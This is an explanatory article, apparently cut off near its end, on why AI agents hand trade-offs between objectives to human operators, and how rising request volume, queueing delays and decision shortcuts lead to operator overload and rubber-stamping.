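# Operator overload and rubber-stamping when a human must settle every trade-off an AI agent meets

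## Why an agent's trade-offs are handed to a human operator

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions itself. Most tasks worth delegating have several objectives to achieve or protect, such as low cost and reliability, and the agent faces a trade-off when doing better on one means doing worse on another. Some designers give the agent a formula for settling trade-offs. Others keep the objectives separate and leave the final choice to an operator, the person who must make or approve the agent's trade-offs while it works. Operator overload occurs when decisions reach this person faster, or in greater number, than they can judge them. Rubber-stamping is approving a proposal without judging it.

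Researchers work both on combining an agent's objectives into one numerical reward and on keeping them separate. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a paper on how agents come to resolve conflicts between objectives, reviews both approaches. These conflicts also arise in ordinary tasks. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), anyone who hands a task to an AI agent has to balance cost, uncertainty, privacy, quality and efficiency, since better agents usually charge more and cheaper ways of running a task are often slower.

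### A choice between suppliers

Suppose a company's purchasing agent scores every supplier from 0 to 10 on saving and on reliability. Supplier A, which is cheap but often late, gets (8, 3). Supplier B gets (5, 7) and supplier C gets (4, 6). A list of scores like this, one per objective, is called a vector. B beats C on both objectives, so a company that wants more saving and more reliability has no reason to buy from C while B is available. B is said to dominate C because it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A does not dominate C, because C is more reliable, and neither A nor B dominates the other.

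An option is non-dominated, or Pareto-optimal, if no other available option dominates it. The set of all such options is the Pareto front, which here consists of A and B. Computing the front requires no judgment about which objective matters more, but without that judgment the scores don't determine whether to choose A or B.

Engineers usually settle the choice by giving each objective a weight based on how much it counts, so that the agent can combine the objectives into one score. If saving has weight *w* and reliability has weight 1 − *w*, A scores 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*, and B scores 7 − 2*w*.

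| Supplier | Saving | Reliability | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

C stays exactly one point behind B whatever the weights. A and B swap ranks when *w*, the weight on saving, is 4/7, or about 0.57. A manager who raises that weight from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore changes which supplier is chosen, and few managers could explain why 0.6 is right rather than 0.5.

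Weighted sums also fail to express some ordinary preferences. Suppose there is a fourth supplier, D, at (6, 5), and a buyer who insists on reliability of at least 5 and then wants the largest saving. That buyer takes D, but no choice of weights ranks D first, because its score of 5 + *w* beats A only if *w* is below 1/2 and beats B only if *w* is above 2/3. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) gives a similar example from mining. An owner prefers a site with two minerals because it keeps two sets of clients at least partly happy, but the site holds less in total, and any weighting would put the equipment at one of the single-mineral sites.

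The gap matters when each order has to meet the standard on its own. Alternating between A and B gives an average of (6.5, 5), which is as reliable as D and saves more, so a buyer who cares only about the yearly average can ignore D. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction with a commuter. Early days make up for late ones if the employer is flexible, but every journey has to be on time if the employer fines each late arrival.

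### Three points at which a person can decide

Most of the theory comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a single numerical reward. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. The multi-objective version gives the agent a separate reward for each objective. A person can then settle the trade-offs by weighting the objectives before the agent learns, choosing one of several learned policies afterwards, or deciding each case as it arises.

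Engineers commonly set the weights in advance. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The engineer attaches a large penalty to floods, a reward to power output and a smaller penalty to unmet irrigation demand, then runs the agent and adjusts the numbers until its behaviour is acceptable. They call this a "semi-blind manual process". The engineer stops at the first acceptable behaviour after trying only a few of the possible weightings, and an untried one may produce a much better policy. The link between weights and outcomes is also often non-linear, so doubling the reward for power need not double the power. In one pair of studies on engaging a wet clutch quickly and smoothly, the first team used a single combined reward and got acceptable results. The second team examined the policies that several different utility functions produce, and some were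 better than anything the first team had reported.

Hayes and colleagues also object that an engineer who sets the numbers for the reservoir is guessing at a government's preferences, a responsibility they think engineers should not have. Combining the objectives into one score also hides that guess. If a robot with a single score smashes a vase when it could have swerved, it can report only that swerving had a value 3.451 lower. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then dispute that estimate or the priority given to the dog over the vase.

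In what Roijers and colleagues call the decision support scenario, users avoid guessing at weights because nobody ever has to state them. The algorithm computes a set of policies, leaving out any that no weighting would make best, and the users inspect the set and pick one. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a new train line that would improve a transport system but spoil a beautiful view. They concede that one could put a price on the view by measuring what happens to nearby house prices, but argue that setting weights means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which people can find much harder than choosing among actual alternatives.

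*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a project in which Bertsimas and colleagues used US registry data to simulate hundreds of ways of distributing donated livers. They recorded total deaths, regional inequality and transport distance for each, plotted the Pareto front, and left the choice among the policies on it to the people responsible for transplant policy. Once those people choose, the rule ranks candidates automatically whenever a liver becomes available, so nobody asks them about individual patients.

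The multi-objective literature covers deciding each case as it arises less than the other points at which a person can step in. Hayes and colleagues describe two scenarios that come close. In "interactive decision support", the agent asks the user to rank possible solutions while it is still learning. In "review and adjust", the user looks over a chosen policy before it runs and may replace it. Both put the person's effort before the work begins, in a limited number of sessions. New tools for such sessions keep appearing, including *ParetoChat* (2026), a chat interface through which a user requests candidate solutions and gradually learns what trade-offs are available. Its evaluation used an AI agent as the decision-maker, with a hidden function scoring the candidates, because experiments with human subjects are expensive and hard to reproduce. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but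 it provides no evidence of how a person copes with a long series of requests.

### Why a person should choose at all

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, start from the ethical, legal and safety frameworks that others have proposed for constraining AI systems. These frameworks differ, but they all require decisions that take several potentially conflicting factors into account. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the standard approach, in which an agent maximises the expected value of a single utility, supports such decisions poorly. They propose that the agent keep a vector of utilities and choose its action by a non-linear rule, which could include a threshold like the one that selected supplier D.

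That is a reason to keep the objectives separate, but it does not by itself justify involving a human, since an agent can apply a threshold rule without asking anyone. The further reason usually offered is that no correct rule exists to give the agent.

Wang argues that it would be wrong to declare that our values weigh efficiency and fairness at precisely 50:50, or at any other exact ratio. This lack of an exact ratio differs from ignorance or disagreement, because a panel of ethicists could agree on every value and every fact, and also agree that several sets of weights are permissible and none is uniquely right. Wang allows exceptions for a few theories, such as pure utilitarianism, that reduce everything to one quantity or put the values in strict order.

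When no weighting is uniquely right, two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Wang's stock example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell incommensurability from a tie. Suppose the buyer at the company has no preference between A and B, and A is then improved slightly, so that it scores (8.5, 3). If A and B had been equal, the improved A would have to be better than B. If the buyer still has no preference, A and B were incommensurable.

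A single weighted score cannot give that result, because at *w* = 4/7, where A and B tie, any improvement to A breaks the tie. A range of permissible weights can give it. If the company accepts any weight on saving from 0.5 to 0.65 as reasonable, B wins at 0.5 and A wins at 0.65, and raising A's saving to 8.5 changes neither outcome. A's saving would have to rise above 9 for A to win at every permissible weight. Wang takes the idea of several permissible rankings from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz.

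Incommensurable is a much narrower category than non-dominated. A supplier at (8.1, 0) would be on the front beside A because it saves slightly more, but almost everyone would readily prefer A. Hard choices can also be trivial, as in Wang's example of choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, where picking at random is appropriate.

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives another reason for a human to make choices that are both hard and serious. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she argues that a person settles a hard choice by committing to an option, and that the commitment makes the option more valuable and shapes what the person values afterwards. Chang holds that machines cannot do this. Her account is demanding, and it fits decisions such as whether to marry better than routine purchases such as ball bearings. A simpler argument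 also covers routine purchases. The money and the deadlines belong to the company, so someone with authority from the company should decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### The argument for one combined score

Many reinforcement learning researchers think it is unnecessary to keep objectives separate. Their view comes from the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton wrote that a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" and regarded multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) sets out to rebut their paper.

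*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) supports this view with a proof that a suitable reward exists whenever all goals and purposes can be rationally expressed, where "rationally" means that preferences satisfy a set of axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can therefore encode only goals that rule out incomparability and incommensurability. Because the theorem assumes that A and B are commensurable, it cannot persuade anyone who thinks they are not. Some goals fall outside the theorem for other reasons. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that, except in degenerate cases, no single reward that depends only on the current step is equivalent to certain multi-objective goals, such as giving one objective strict priority over another or making the worst score as high as possible. An agent could follow either of those goals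 without an operator, so this result, like the 2018 argument of Vamplew and colleagues, counts against using a single reward but leaves open whether an operator is needed.

The practical case for a combined score is stronger than the theoretical one. Sometimes the weights are known. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a mine's minerals have market prices, and the price per kilo is the weight. If the purchasing company knows how much a late delivery costs, it can convert reliability into money and choose between A and B by arithmetic. Roijers and colleagues also assume that anyone who selects a policy applies some weighting or other function, even if only in their head. On that assumption, an operator who picks A by weighting the objectives reveals a weight of at least 4/7 on saving, and the agent might as well learn the operator's weight instead of continuing to ask.

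Wang replies that the operator's pick does not reveal that much, because the record shows the same "A" whether the operator preferred A, found the two options incommensurable and picked arbitrarily, or found them incommensurable and then deliberated into a preference. This seems right, but it supports handing over only the choices that really are hard. Where a company has prices, or a fixed priority that it can write down, handing the trade-off to a person achieves very little.

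### Sending every unresolved trade-off to the operator

In the strictest design, the operator settles every trade-off. For each purchase, the agent collects the available options, scores them on each objective and discards the dominated ones. If one option remains, the agent takes it. If two or more remain, it sends them to the operator with their scores, waits, and carries out the answer. Nobody gives the agent weights or a standing rule that would cover the next case. The operator gets the easy choices as well as the hard ones, because an agent that only discards dominated options cannot tell which choices are easy.

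Handing trade-offs to an operator looks like the cautious choice because a person decides each one and no engineer has to guess the company's priorities. The operator compares actual suppliers, which should be easier than naming an exact weight, and can question an implausible 7 for reliability because the scores are shown separately. If the company's priorities change, the operator can choose differently without anyone retraining the agent. The number of objectives is also often small enough to take in at a glance. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) report in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that most work in the field considers only two to four, although they also cite a system for tuning language models that balances nineteen.

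Removing the bad options in advance protects a company from a careless operator less than it seems to. The operator cannot select C, but C was a bad option only because B was available. For a company that puts less than 3/7 of the weight on saving, C would have been a better purchase than A, and the company still gets A if the operator approves it without looking.

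## How many trade-offs arrive, and how long the operator has for each

An agent that sends every unresolved trade-off to its operator can decide alone only when one option dominates all the others. This happens less often as the number of options and objectives grows.

### How few choices dominance settles

Suppose each option's score on each objective is random and independent of its other scores. With two options and two objectives, one option is better on both half the time. Each further objective halves that chance, so the operator has to settle half of these choices with two objectives, three quarters with three and seven eighths with four. Adding options also leaves more choices to the operator. The agent can choose among ten suppliers without the operator only if one supplier is best on every objective, which happens one time in ten with two objectives and one time in a hundred with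 three.

With more than a handful of options, then, almost every choice goes to the operator anyway, and extra objectives mainly lengthen the list that the operator has to read. Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1978), in *On the Average Number of Maxima in a Set of Vectors and Applications*, gave a recursion for the average length of that list. Rank *n* options from best to worst on one objective. Only the *k* − 1 options above it can dominate the option in *k*th place, so that option is on the Pareto front if it is non-dominated among the top *k* on the remaining objectives. Write A(*n*, *d*) for the average number of non-dominated options among *n* options with *d* objectives. The option in *k*th place is then on the front with probability A(*k*, *d* − 1)/*k*, and adding these probabilities gives

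A(*n*, *d*) = A(1, *d* − 1)/1 + A(2, *d* − 1)/2 + … + A(*n*, *d* − 1)/*n*.

The recursion starts from A(*n*, 1) = 1, because with one objective there is one best option. With two objectives and 100 options, it gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2.

| Objectives | Average number of non-dominated options among 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 93.8 |

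Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, found the number of objectives at which almost no option dominates another. For a large number of options *n*, this threshold is about 2.885 times the natural logarithm of *n*, which comes to 13 objectives for 100 options. A direct count is consistent with this, because 100 options form 9,900 ordered pairs, and with 13 objectives the first option in a pair has a 1 in 8,192 chance of dominating the second. On average, the whole set therefore contains about one case of dominance.

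These figures depend on the scores being independent. The front shrinks if cheap suppliers also tend to be reliable, because a few of them dominate most of the rest, and it grows if cheaper suppliers are usually less reliable. *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* (2018) covers a two-objective case in which the front grows with the square root of the number of options, compared with only logarithmic growth for independent scores. In the extreme case, every option's scores add up to the same total, so a gain on one objective means a loss on another. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) uses this kind of data as a stress test because practically no option drops out. Suppliers in a competitive market may be closer to this extreme than to independence, since a supplier that is both more expensive and less reliable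 than a rival tends to lose its customers.

### How often principles conflict in real model outputs

Random scores can also exaggerate the problem, because many objectives have no bearing on a given choice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured conflict between written principles for chatbots, using pairs of responses from the test portions of two public datasets of human preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. For each pair, the language model GPT-4o considered 21 principles one at a time, such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. It judged which response better followed each principle, and could answer that neither did.

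Buyl and colleagues count a conflict when at least two principles favour different responses, so neither response dominates the other. They found conflicts in 15–20% of response pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either. If the results for the 21 principles had been independent coin tosses, nearly every pair would have been in conflict.

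The rate may not carry over to agents. Both datasets concern safety, where principles such as rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism probably tend to agree, and the pairs are chatbot answers rather than actions with costs and deadlines. Buyl and colleagues also acknowledge that applying even one principle can take discretion, which GPT-4o exercised in their study. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a later discussion of the same results, says that a large portion of the data calls for discretion, but that portion includes pairs where no principle favors either answer as well as pairs where principles conflict. When no stated principle favors either option, an agent could pick at random without going against any of them.

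Rewriting the principles may not help. Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles would leave fewer pairs without a preference but probably create more conflicts, while making principles more specific could reduce conflicts but leave more pairs without a preference. Ranking the principles in a strict order wouldn't reproduce the human choices. In the HH-RLHF pairs, people sided most often with principles against conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and seldom with helpfulness, but they didn't side with any principle every time.

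Even where the principles agreed, people also chose against them, in 28.9% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 14.4% of the PKU pairs. Some of these disagreements may be GPT-4o's mistakes, so the figures don't cleanly measure human carelessness. Still, they make it hard to assume that a person will settle a case according to the stated principles.

### Requests per hour

Recent counts from working agents measure actions or permission requests rather than trade-offs. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026. The average session lasted 62.6 minutes and contained 43.6 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a test, or about 42 an hour. The user sent only about six prompts per session, and the agent worked unprompted between them.

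The median session lasted 4.2 minutes and had 13 tool calls, far below the average of 43.6 calls. The dataset's totals imply an even higher average of about 57. Sessions also include time when the agent is idle, waiting for the user to type. If we count only the time between a prompt and the agent's final answer, the averages imply about 69 calls an hour.

Most tool calls involve no significant trade-off. If one in five did, an agent making 42 calls an hour would send its operator about eight trade-offs an hour. The one-in-five figure is the upper rate from Buyl and colleagues, used here without evidence that it applies to tool calls.

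Permission requests are closer to what an operator sees. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers who approve a coding agent's actions face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. The post announces a product change that removes most of those requests, so the company had a reason to stress the burden. At two minutes each, 240 decisions would fill an eight-hour workday.

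The load can also fall. Anthropic reports that the average number of human interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop is consistent with better agents, though less watchful users would also intervene less.

### The arithmetic of the queue

Utilisation is the operator time that arriving requests require, divided by the operator time available. An operator who needs two minutes per request can handle 30 an hour, so 24 requests an hour mean a utilisation of 80%. Some requests have to wait even when utilisation is below 100%, because they arrive in clusters and the operator can't use a quiet ten minutes to judge requests that the agents haven't sent yet.

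In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and judgement times vary widely around their average. A new request finds an average of L others waiting or under review. Each request, including the new one, takes two minutes on average, so the average time from arrival to decision is W = (L + 1)/30 hours. L also equals the hourly arrival rate multiplied by W, because that is how many requests arrive on average while one passes through. Combining these equations gives W = 1/(30 − arrivals per hour) hours.

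| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 21 | 70% | 7 minutes | 2.3 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 29 |

Going from 15 to 21 arrivals an hour adds about three minutes to the wait, while going from 27 to 29 adds forty. A manager who sees the operator keeping up at 24 an hour could easily conclude that there is room for a few more.

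The mix of cases also affects the wait, because the strict design sends the operator easy choices along with hard ones. Suppose nine in ten requests take 30 seconds and the tenth takes fifteen and a half minutes, which still averages two minutes. At 24 arrivals an hour, the simpler model gives an average wait of 8 minutes before the operator starts on a request. The standard formula for variable service times (the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula) gives about 24 minutes, even though most of the queued requests need only 30 seconds each.

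At 60 arrivals an hour, the average wait never settles, because the operator falls behind by 30 requests every hour. An eight-hour day ends with 240 requests waiting, which is another full day's work. Cutting each judgement to one minute would not be enough, since utilisation would be 100% and the operator would have no spare time to clear the backlog from random clusters. To restore a ten-minute average wait, the operator would have to judge each case in about 55 seconds.

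All of this assumes that agents keep sending requests while earlier ones wait. A single agent that stops for every answer has at most one request waiting. If it meets a trade-off after every minute of work and the operator takes two minutes to answer, it sends 20 requests an hour instead of 60 and is idle two thirds of the time. A long queue therefore requires either several agents or an agent that does other work while it waits, and companies have reason to want both because each gets more work done.

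### What gives way

When more requests arrive than the operator has time for, some wait, some go unanswered, or the operator thinks less about each.

Delay is easy to notice because the requests carry timestamps, the agents stand idle, and whoever ordered the ball bearings asks where they are. Dropped requests also leave a trace if the system keeps a list of unanswered ones. They are harder to find if the agent proceeds with a default after a time limit, because the purchase goes through and nobody complains.

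Less thought is the least visible of the three because it removes the other two. An operator who spends 55 seconds per case instead of two minutes clears the queue, and the agents keep working. If the operator chooses supplier A, the record looks the same whether the comparison took 55 seconds or two minutes. The company could log how long each judgement took, but a fast answer may only mean an easy case. To find out whether the choices got worse, it would have to give the operator some of the same cases again without time pressure, which it is unlikely to do when operator time is already short.

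This also makes utilisation hard to use as a warning. If the two minutes in the calculation were measured on an operator who was already hurrying, utilisation will look comfortably low.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent but not with hundreds. Roboticists have tried to put a number on the limit. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call it fan-out, the number of robots that one person can control at once. It depends on the interaction time, which is how long the person needs to attend to a robot, and the neglect time, which is how long the robot then performs acceptably by itself:

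fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

An agent that sends the operator eight trade-offs per hour of work runs for about seven and a half minutes between them. If each judgement takes two minutes, the fan-out is (7.5 + 2)/2, or about 4.75 agents per operator. This is a ceiling because it assumes that the operator is never idle and no agent ever waits, which would require the agents to take turns perfectly.

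In a simulation of uncrewed aircraft, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that including the time vehicles spent waiting cut the predicted number of vehicles per operator by up to 67%. The largest part came from operators losing track of the situation and so failing to notice that a vehicle needed them. Even when the automation acted by default and the operator only handled exceptions, capacity was 20% lower than the estimate that left out waiting time.

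Overload reduces the quality of an operator's work as well as its speed. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight toward urgent targets. With 16 missiles, the participants did significantly worse on three performance measures and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain propose that performance drops significantly above 70% utilisation. In the queue above, 70% is 21 requests an hour, and the average request is still answered in about seven minutes. For the agents with a fan-out of 4.75, it would mean about three agents per operator.

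I would not treat 70% as a constant of human nature.

The limit comes from one kind of task, which operators did under time pressure and experimenters scored. Most fan-out research concerns vehicles that need steering or retargeting. Experimenters can score whether a missile reaches its target, but a choice to buy from A rather than B has no such score, so an operator who is past the limit may get no sign of it.

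### Too many decisions, or too little time for one

Everything so far concerns overload by number, where the decisions together take more time than the operator has. A company can relieve it by hiring a second operator. Overload by speed occurs when a decision is due before anyone could judge it, even if the operator has nothing else to do. One two-minute judgement a day takes up less than half a percent of the operator's working time, but if the answer is due in ten seconds, neither that operator nor an additional one can give a considered answer.

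The clearest case is driving, where a self-driving car's planning software chooses a path at every time step, weighing safety against comfort and progress. Wang points out that handing all the hard choices to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could create severe safety hazards. He expects the same problems in algorithmic trading and some medical and military uses, and suggests concentrating on agents that don't have to choose very often or very fast.

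A long queue can also make the operator miss deadlines that would otherwise leave enough time. Suppose a supplier's offer lapses after five minutes and a judgement takes two minutes on average. At 24 arrivals an hour, the simple queueing model predicts that 61% of answers will be late. At 15 an hour, 29% are still late, although the operator is free half the time. About 8% would be late even with no queue, because some judgements take more than five minutes.

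## What people do when they must weigh many objectives again and again

The queue calculations allowed two minutes for each judgement. How well an operator can judge in that time depends partly on the number of objectives, even if the agent only lists the options and their scores without recommending one.

*Effects of many conflicting objectives on decision-makers' cognitive burden and decision consistency* (Kivikangas, Vilkkumaa and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment on a task much like the operator's. Participants made a series of choices between non-dominated options while the researchers varied the number of objectives. The researchers took physiological measurements, recorded behaviour and collected participants' own reports. With more objectives, participants' mental burden rose significantly, they turned to strategies that considered only some of the objectives, and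 their decisions became less consistent.

Inconsistent choices aren't necessarily bad. If the merits of two suppliers can't be measured on a common scale, a buyer can reasonably pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday. Extra objectives can also bring options closer together, because strengths and weaknesses are more likely to cancel out, and people waver more between close options. Either effect could lower consistency without any overload. But the narrower strategies suggest overload. People who leave out objectives to save effort may leave out different ones each time, so their choices vary although their values haven't changed. Whatever the cause, an agent that tries to learn the operator's weights from past choices gets noisier data when it also has more weights to learn.

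### Shortcuts that leave something out

Psychologists call the weighted sum a compensatory strategy, because a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. Many shortcuts don't allow this. *Democrats and Republicans choose solar panels in very similar ways* describes one called *take-the-best*, in which a person compares the options on the most important objective and picks whichever is ahead. They move to the next most important objective only if the options tie, and pick at random if the options tie on everything.

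A person using *elimination by aspects*, a strategy from the psychologist Amos Tversky, sets a minimum on one objective, discards every option that falls short, and repeats this with other objectives until one option remains. *Tallying* means considering all the objectives but ignoring their weights, then choosing the option that is ahead on the most objectives.

These shortcuts can give different answers. In a practice question from *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, participants judged which of two countries would have the higher gross domestic product the next year. Tallying favours the country that is ahead on four economic indicators. Take-the-best favours the other country, which is ahead on only one, because that indicator is the most predictive of those on which the two differ.

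Suppose the purchasing company adds a third objective, product quality. An operator who thought it over would put 40% of the weight on saving, 35% on reliability and 25% on quality.

| Supplier | Saving | Reliability | Quality | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5.25 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5.95 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.40 |

No supplier dominates another, so the agent sends all three to the operator. An operator who weighs every objective picks B. A hurried operator who looks at saving first picks A. One who discards suppliers that score below 6 on saving, and then those below 5 on reliability, picks D. Regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one by the operator's own values, is 0.70 for A and 0.55 for D.

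Choosing D isn't always a mistake. For the earlier buyer who insisted on reliability of at least 5, the threshold was a preference. The threshold is a shortcut only for an operator who, with more time, would give up one point of saving for B's better reliability and quality.

Experimenters can create such reversals deliberately. *Performance of aging consumers in an e-commerce product choice task* had people choose among three washing machines, with plus signs showing how much each feature mattered. In the hardest version, weighing everything leads to the second machine, tallying to the first and take-the-best to the third. In the easiest version, all three strategies lead to the same machine, so researchers can't tell from a correct answer how the person reached it.

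How often a shortcut reverses a choice depends on the weights. Take two options whose differences on the three objectives are independent and follow the same normal distribution, centred on zero. Choosing on the first objective alone then contradicts the weighted sum with probability

arccos(*w*₁ / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃²)) / π,

which is about 26% for the operator's weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The shortcut never fails when one option dominates the other, because the dominating option also wins on the first objective. But the agent settles those pairs itself, and with three objectives they make up a quarter of the total. Among the pairs that reach the operator, the shortcut therefore fails in about 35%. Removing dominated options saves the operator work, but it removes exactly the cases in which a careless choice would have done no harm.

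Many of these reversals happen between options with nearly equal scores, where the wrong choice is only slightly worse. The failure rate also drops when one objective outweighs the others. An operator who puts 80% of the weight on saving loses little by looking at saving first.

### What time pressure changes

Weighing every objective takes a lot of reading. With four objectives and 100 independent options, the Pareto front holds about 28 options on average, so the operator has 112 scores to read. An operator with two minutes could spend about a second on each score, which would leave no time to weigh them. An operator who looks only at saving has 28 scores to read and doesn't need to combine them with any others.

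John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson estimated how much effort such shortcuts save by counting the elementary steps each strategy needs. The shortcuts needed far fewer steps and lost only a little accuracy, according to Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026) in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*. Payne and colleagues also ran a task that hid the scores until participants uncovered them, so they could see what each person looked at. People relied more on shortcuts when time was short.

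*Exploring Shopper's Browsing Behavior and Attention Level with an EEG Biosensor Cap* cites a finding by Payne and colleagues that people under moderate time pressure work faster and become slightly more selective, while people under heavy pressure skim.

Experiments that hide scores until participants look them up may exaggerate how much people leave out, because each extra look takes effort. When Glöckner and Betsch showed participants all the information at once, most made choices that matched a weighted sum, in about a second and a half. Atun and colleagues got a similar result with 54 people in Paris who chose between pairs of job candidates. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 9 on three, four or five attributes, and participants had three to five seconds per choice, depending on the number of attributes. Participants picked the candidate with the higher weighted score 84% of the time.

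Participants still became slower, less accurate and less confident as the number of attributes grew. When the most important attribute favoured one candidate and the weighted score favoured the other, they followed the weighted score 62% of the time with three attributes, 57% with four and 56% with five. This decline was small, and about two thirds of the participants mostly followed the weighted score however many attributes there were.

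Unlike an operator, the participants were told how much each attribute counted, worked with the same weights throughout and learned after every choice whether they had been right. The experiment shows that people can quickly combine a handful of numbers once somebody has decided how much each one counts.

Atun and colleagues also simulated a chooser who looks at only one attribute per decision, picked at random with probability proportional to its importance. The weights estimated from this chooser's decisions looked like those of a chooser who had weighed every attribute. So a company that infers sensible weights from an operator's past decisions can't conclude that the operator considered all the objectives in any single case.

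In the laboratory, Atun and colleagues could tell the difference from accuracy and response times. The simulated chooser was right only 73% of the time with three attributes and 67% with five, and nearly half of the participants who usually followed the weighted score were too accurate to have been using even an improved version of the shortcut. The rest didn't answer faster when the candidates differed sharply on individual attributes, as someone who relies on one attribute should.

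### Negotiating over several issues at once

Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, looked for the number of issues in a negotiation beyond which people stop coping. Their 32 participants played tenants negotiating a rental with the language model GPT-4 as the landlord. Each negotiation covered one, three, five or seven issues, such as which utilities the rent included, and each issue had seven possible settlements. Tenants had a private table showing how many points each settlement was worth to them, but couldn't see the landlord's table.

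The tenants' results, as a share of the points available, held steady from one issue to three. They then fell by about one standard deviation between three issues and five, and by about as much between five and seven. Tenants also became less confident in their results and less satisfied with their strategies. Because the experiment increased the number of issues by two each time, the decline could begin at four issues or at five.

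Adding issues to a negotiation can help, because it gives both sides more to trade. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai cite studies of bargaining between people in which extra issues improved the joint result, and others in which the complexity overwhelmed the negotiators. They also cite a meta-analysis of over 300 papers that found a sharp threshold at three issues when people negotiate with each other.

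Participants then negotiated again with a visual aid, a grid with a row for each issue and a column for each settlement. Settlements were green if they were good for the tenant and the landlord seemed likely to accept them. The software estimated the landlord's preferences from the offers made by GPT-4, which played the landlord. Each offer raised the estimated probability of the proposed settlement, raised that of neighbouring settlements by less, and lowered that of settlements outside the range of past offers. A bar below the grid narrowed as the range of likely agreements narrowed.

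With the aid, the tenants' results no longer fell significantly as issues were added. At seven issues, the agreements were on average 12.4 points closer to the Pareto front than without the aid, while at one issue the difference was 0.09. However, every participant negotiated without the aid first, so practice may explain some of the gain. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because participants who had seen the aid could not go back to negotiating as if they hadn't. Practice could also have helped most at seven issues, where the tenants had the most room to improve.

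Choosing for an agent is in some ways easier than this negotiation. The operator faces no landlord with hidden preferences, the options don't change in response to the operator, and all the scores can stay on the screen. But the tenants had a table that gave the value of every settlement, with every issue counting equally, so they never had to decide how much they cared about utilities compared with a pet policy. That decision is most of an operator's work. The fall after three issues is therefore good evidence that people have trouble tracking many trade-offs at once, but it only weakly supports a limit of three objectives per request. A similar aid for operators would need to know their preferences before it could colour anything green, and the colouring would come close to a recommendation.

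Interactive optimisation, in which a person steers the search for options, reduces the load by showing only a few options at a time. Some methods ask for a target on each objective, and others ask which objectives may get worse. Still others start from a poor option and improve every objective at once, so the person never has to give anything up along the way. In all of these methods, every round concerns the same problem, so what a person learns about the trade-offs in one round helps in the next. But an AI agent's operator may settle an order of ball bearings and then get a choice between couriers, where the trade-offs are different.

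### Tiredness over a day and overload at one moment

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions wears people down and makes their later decisions worse. It differs from overload, which can affect an operator on the first request of the morning.

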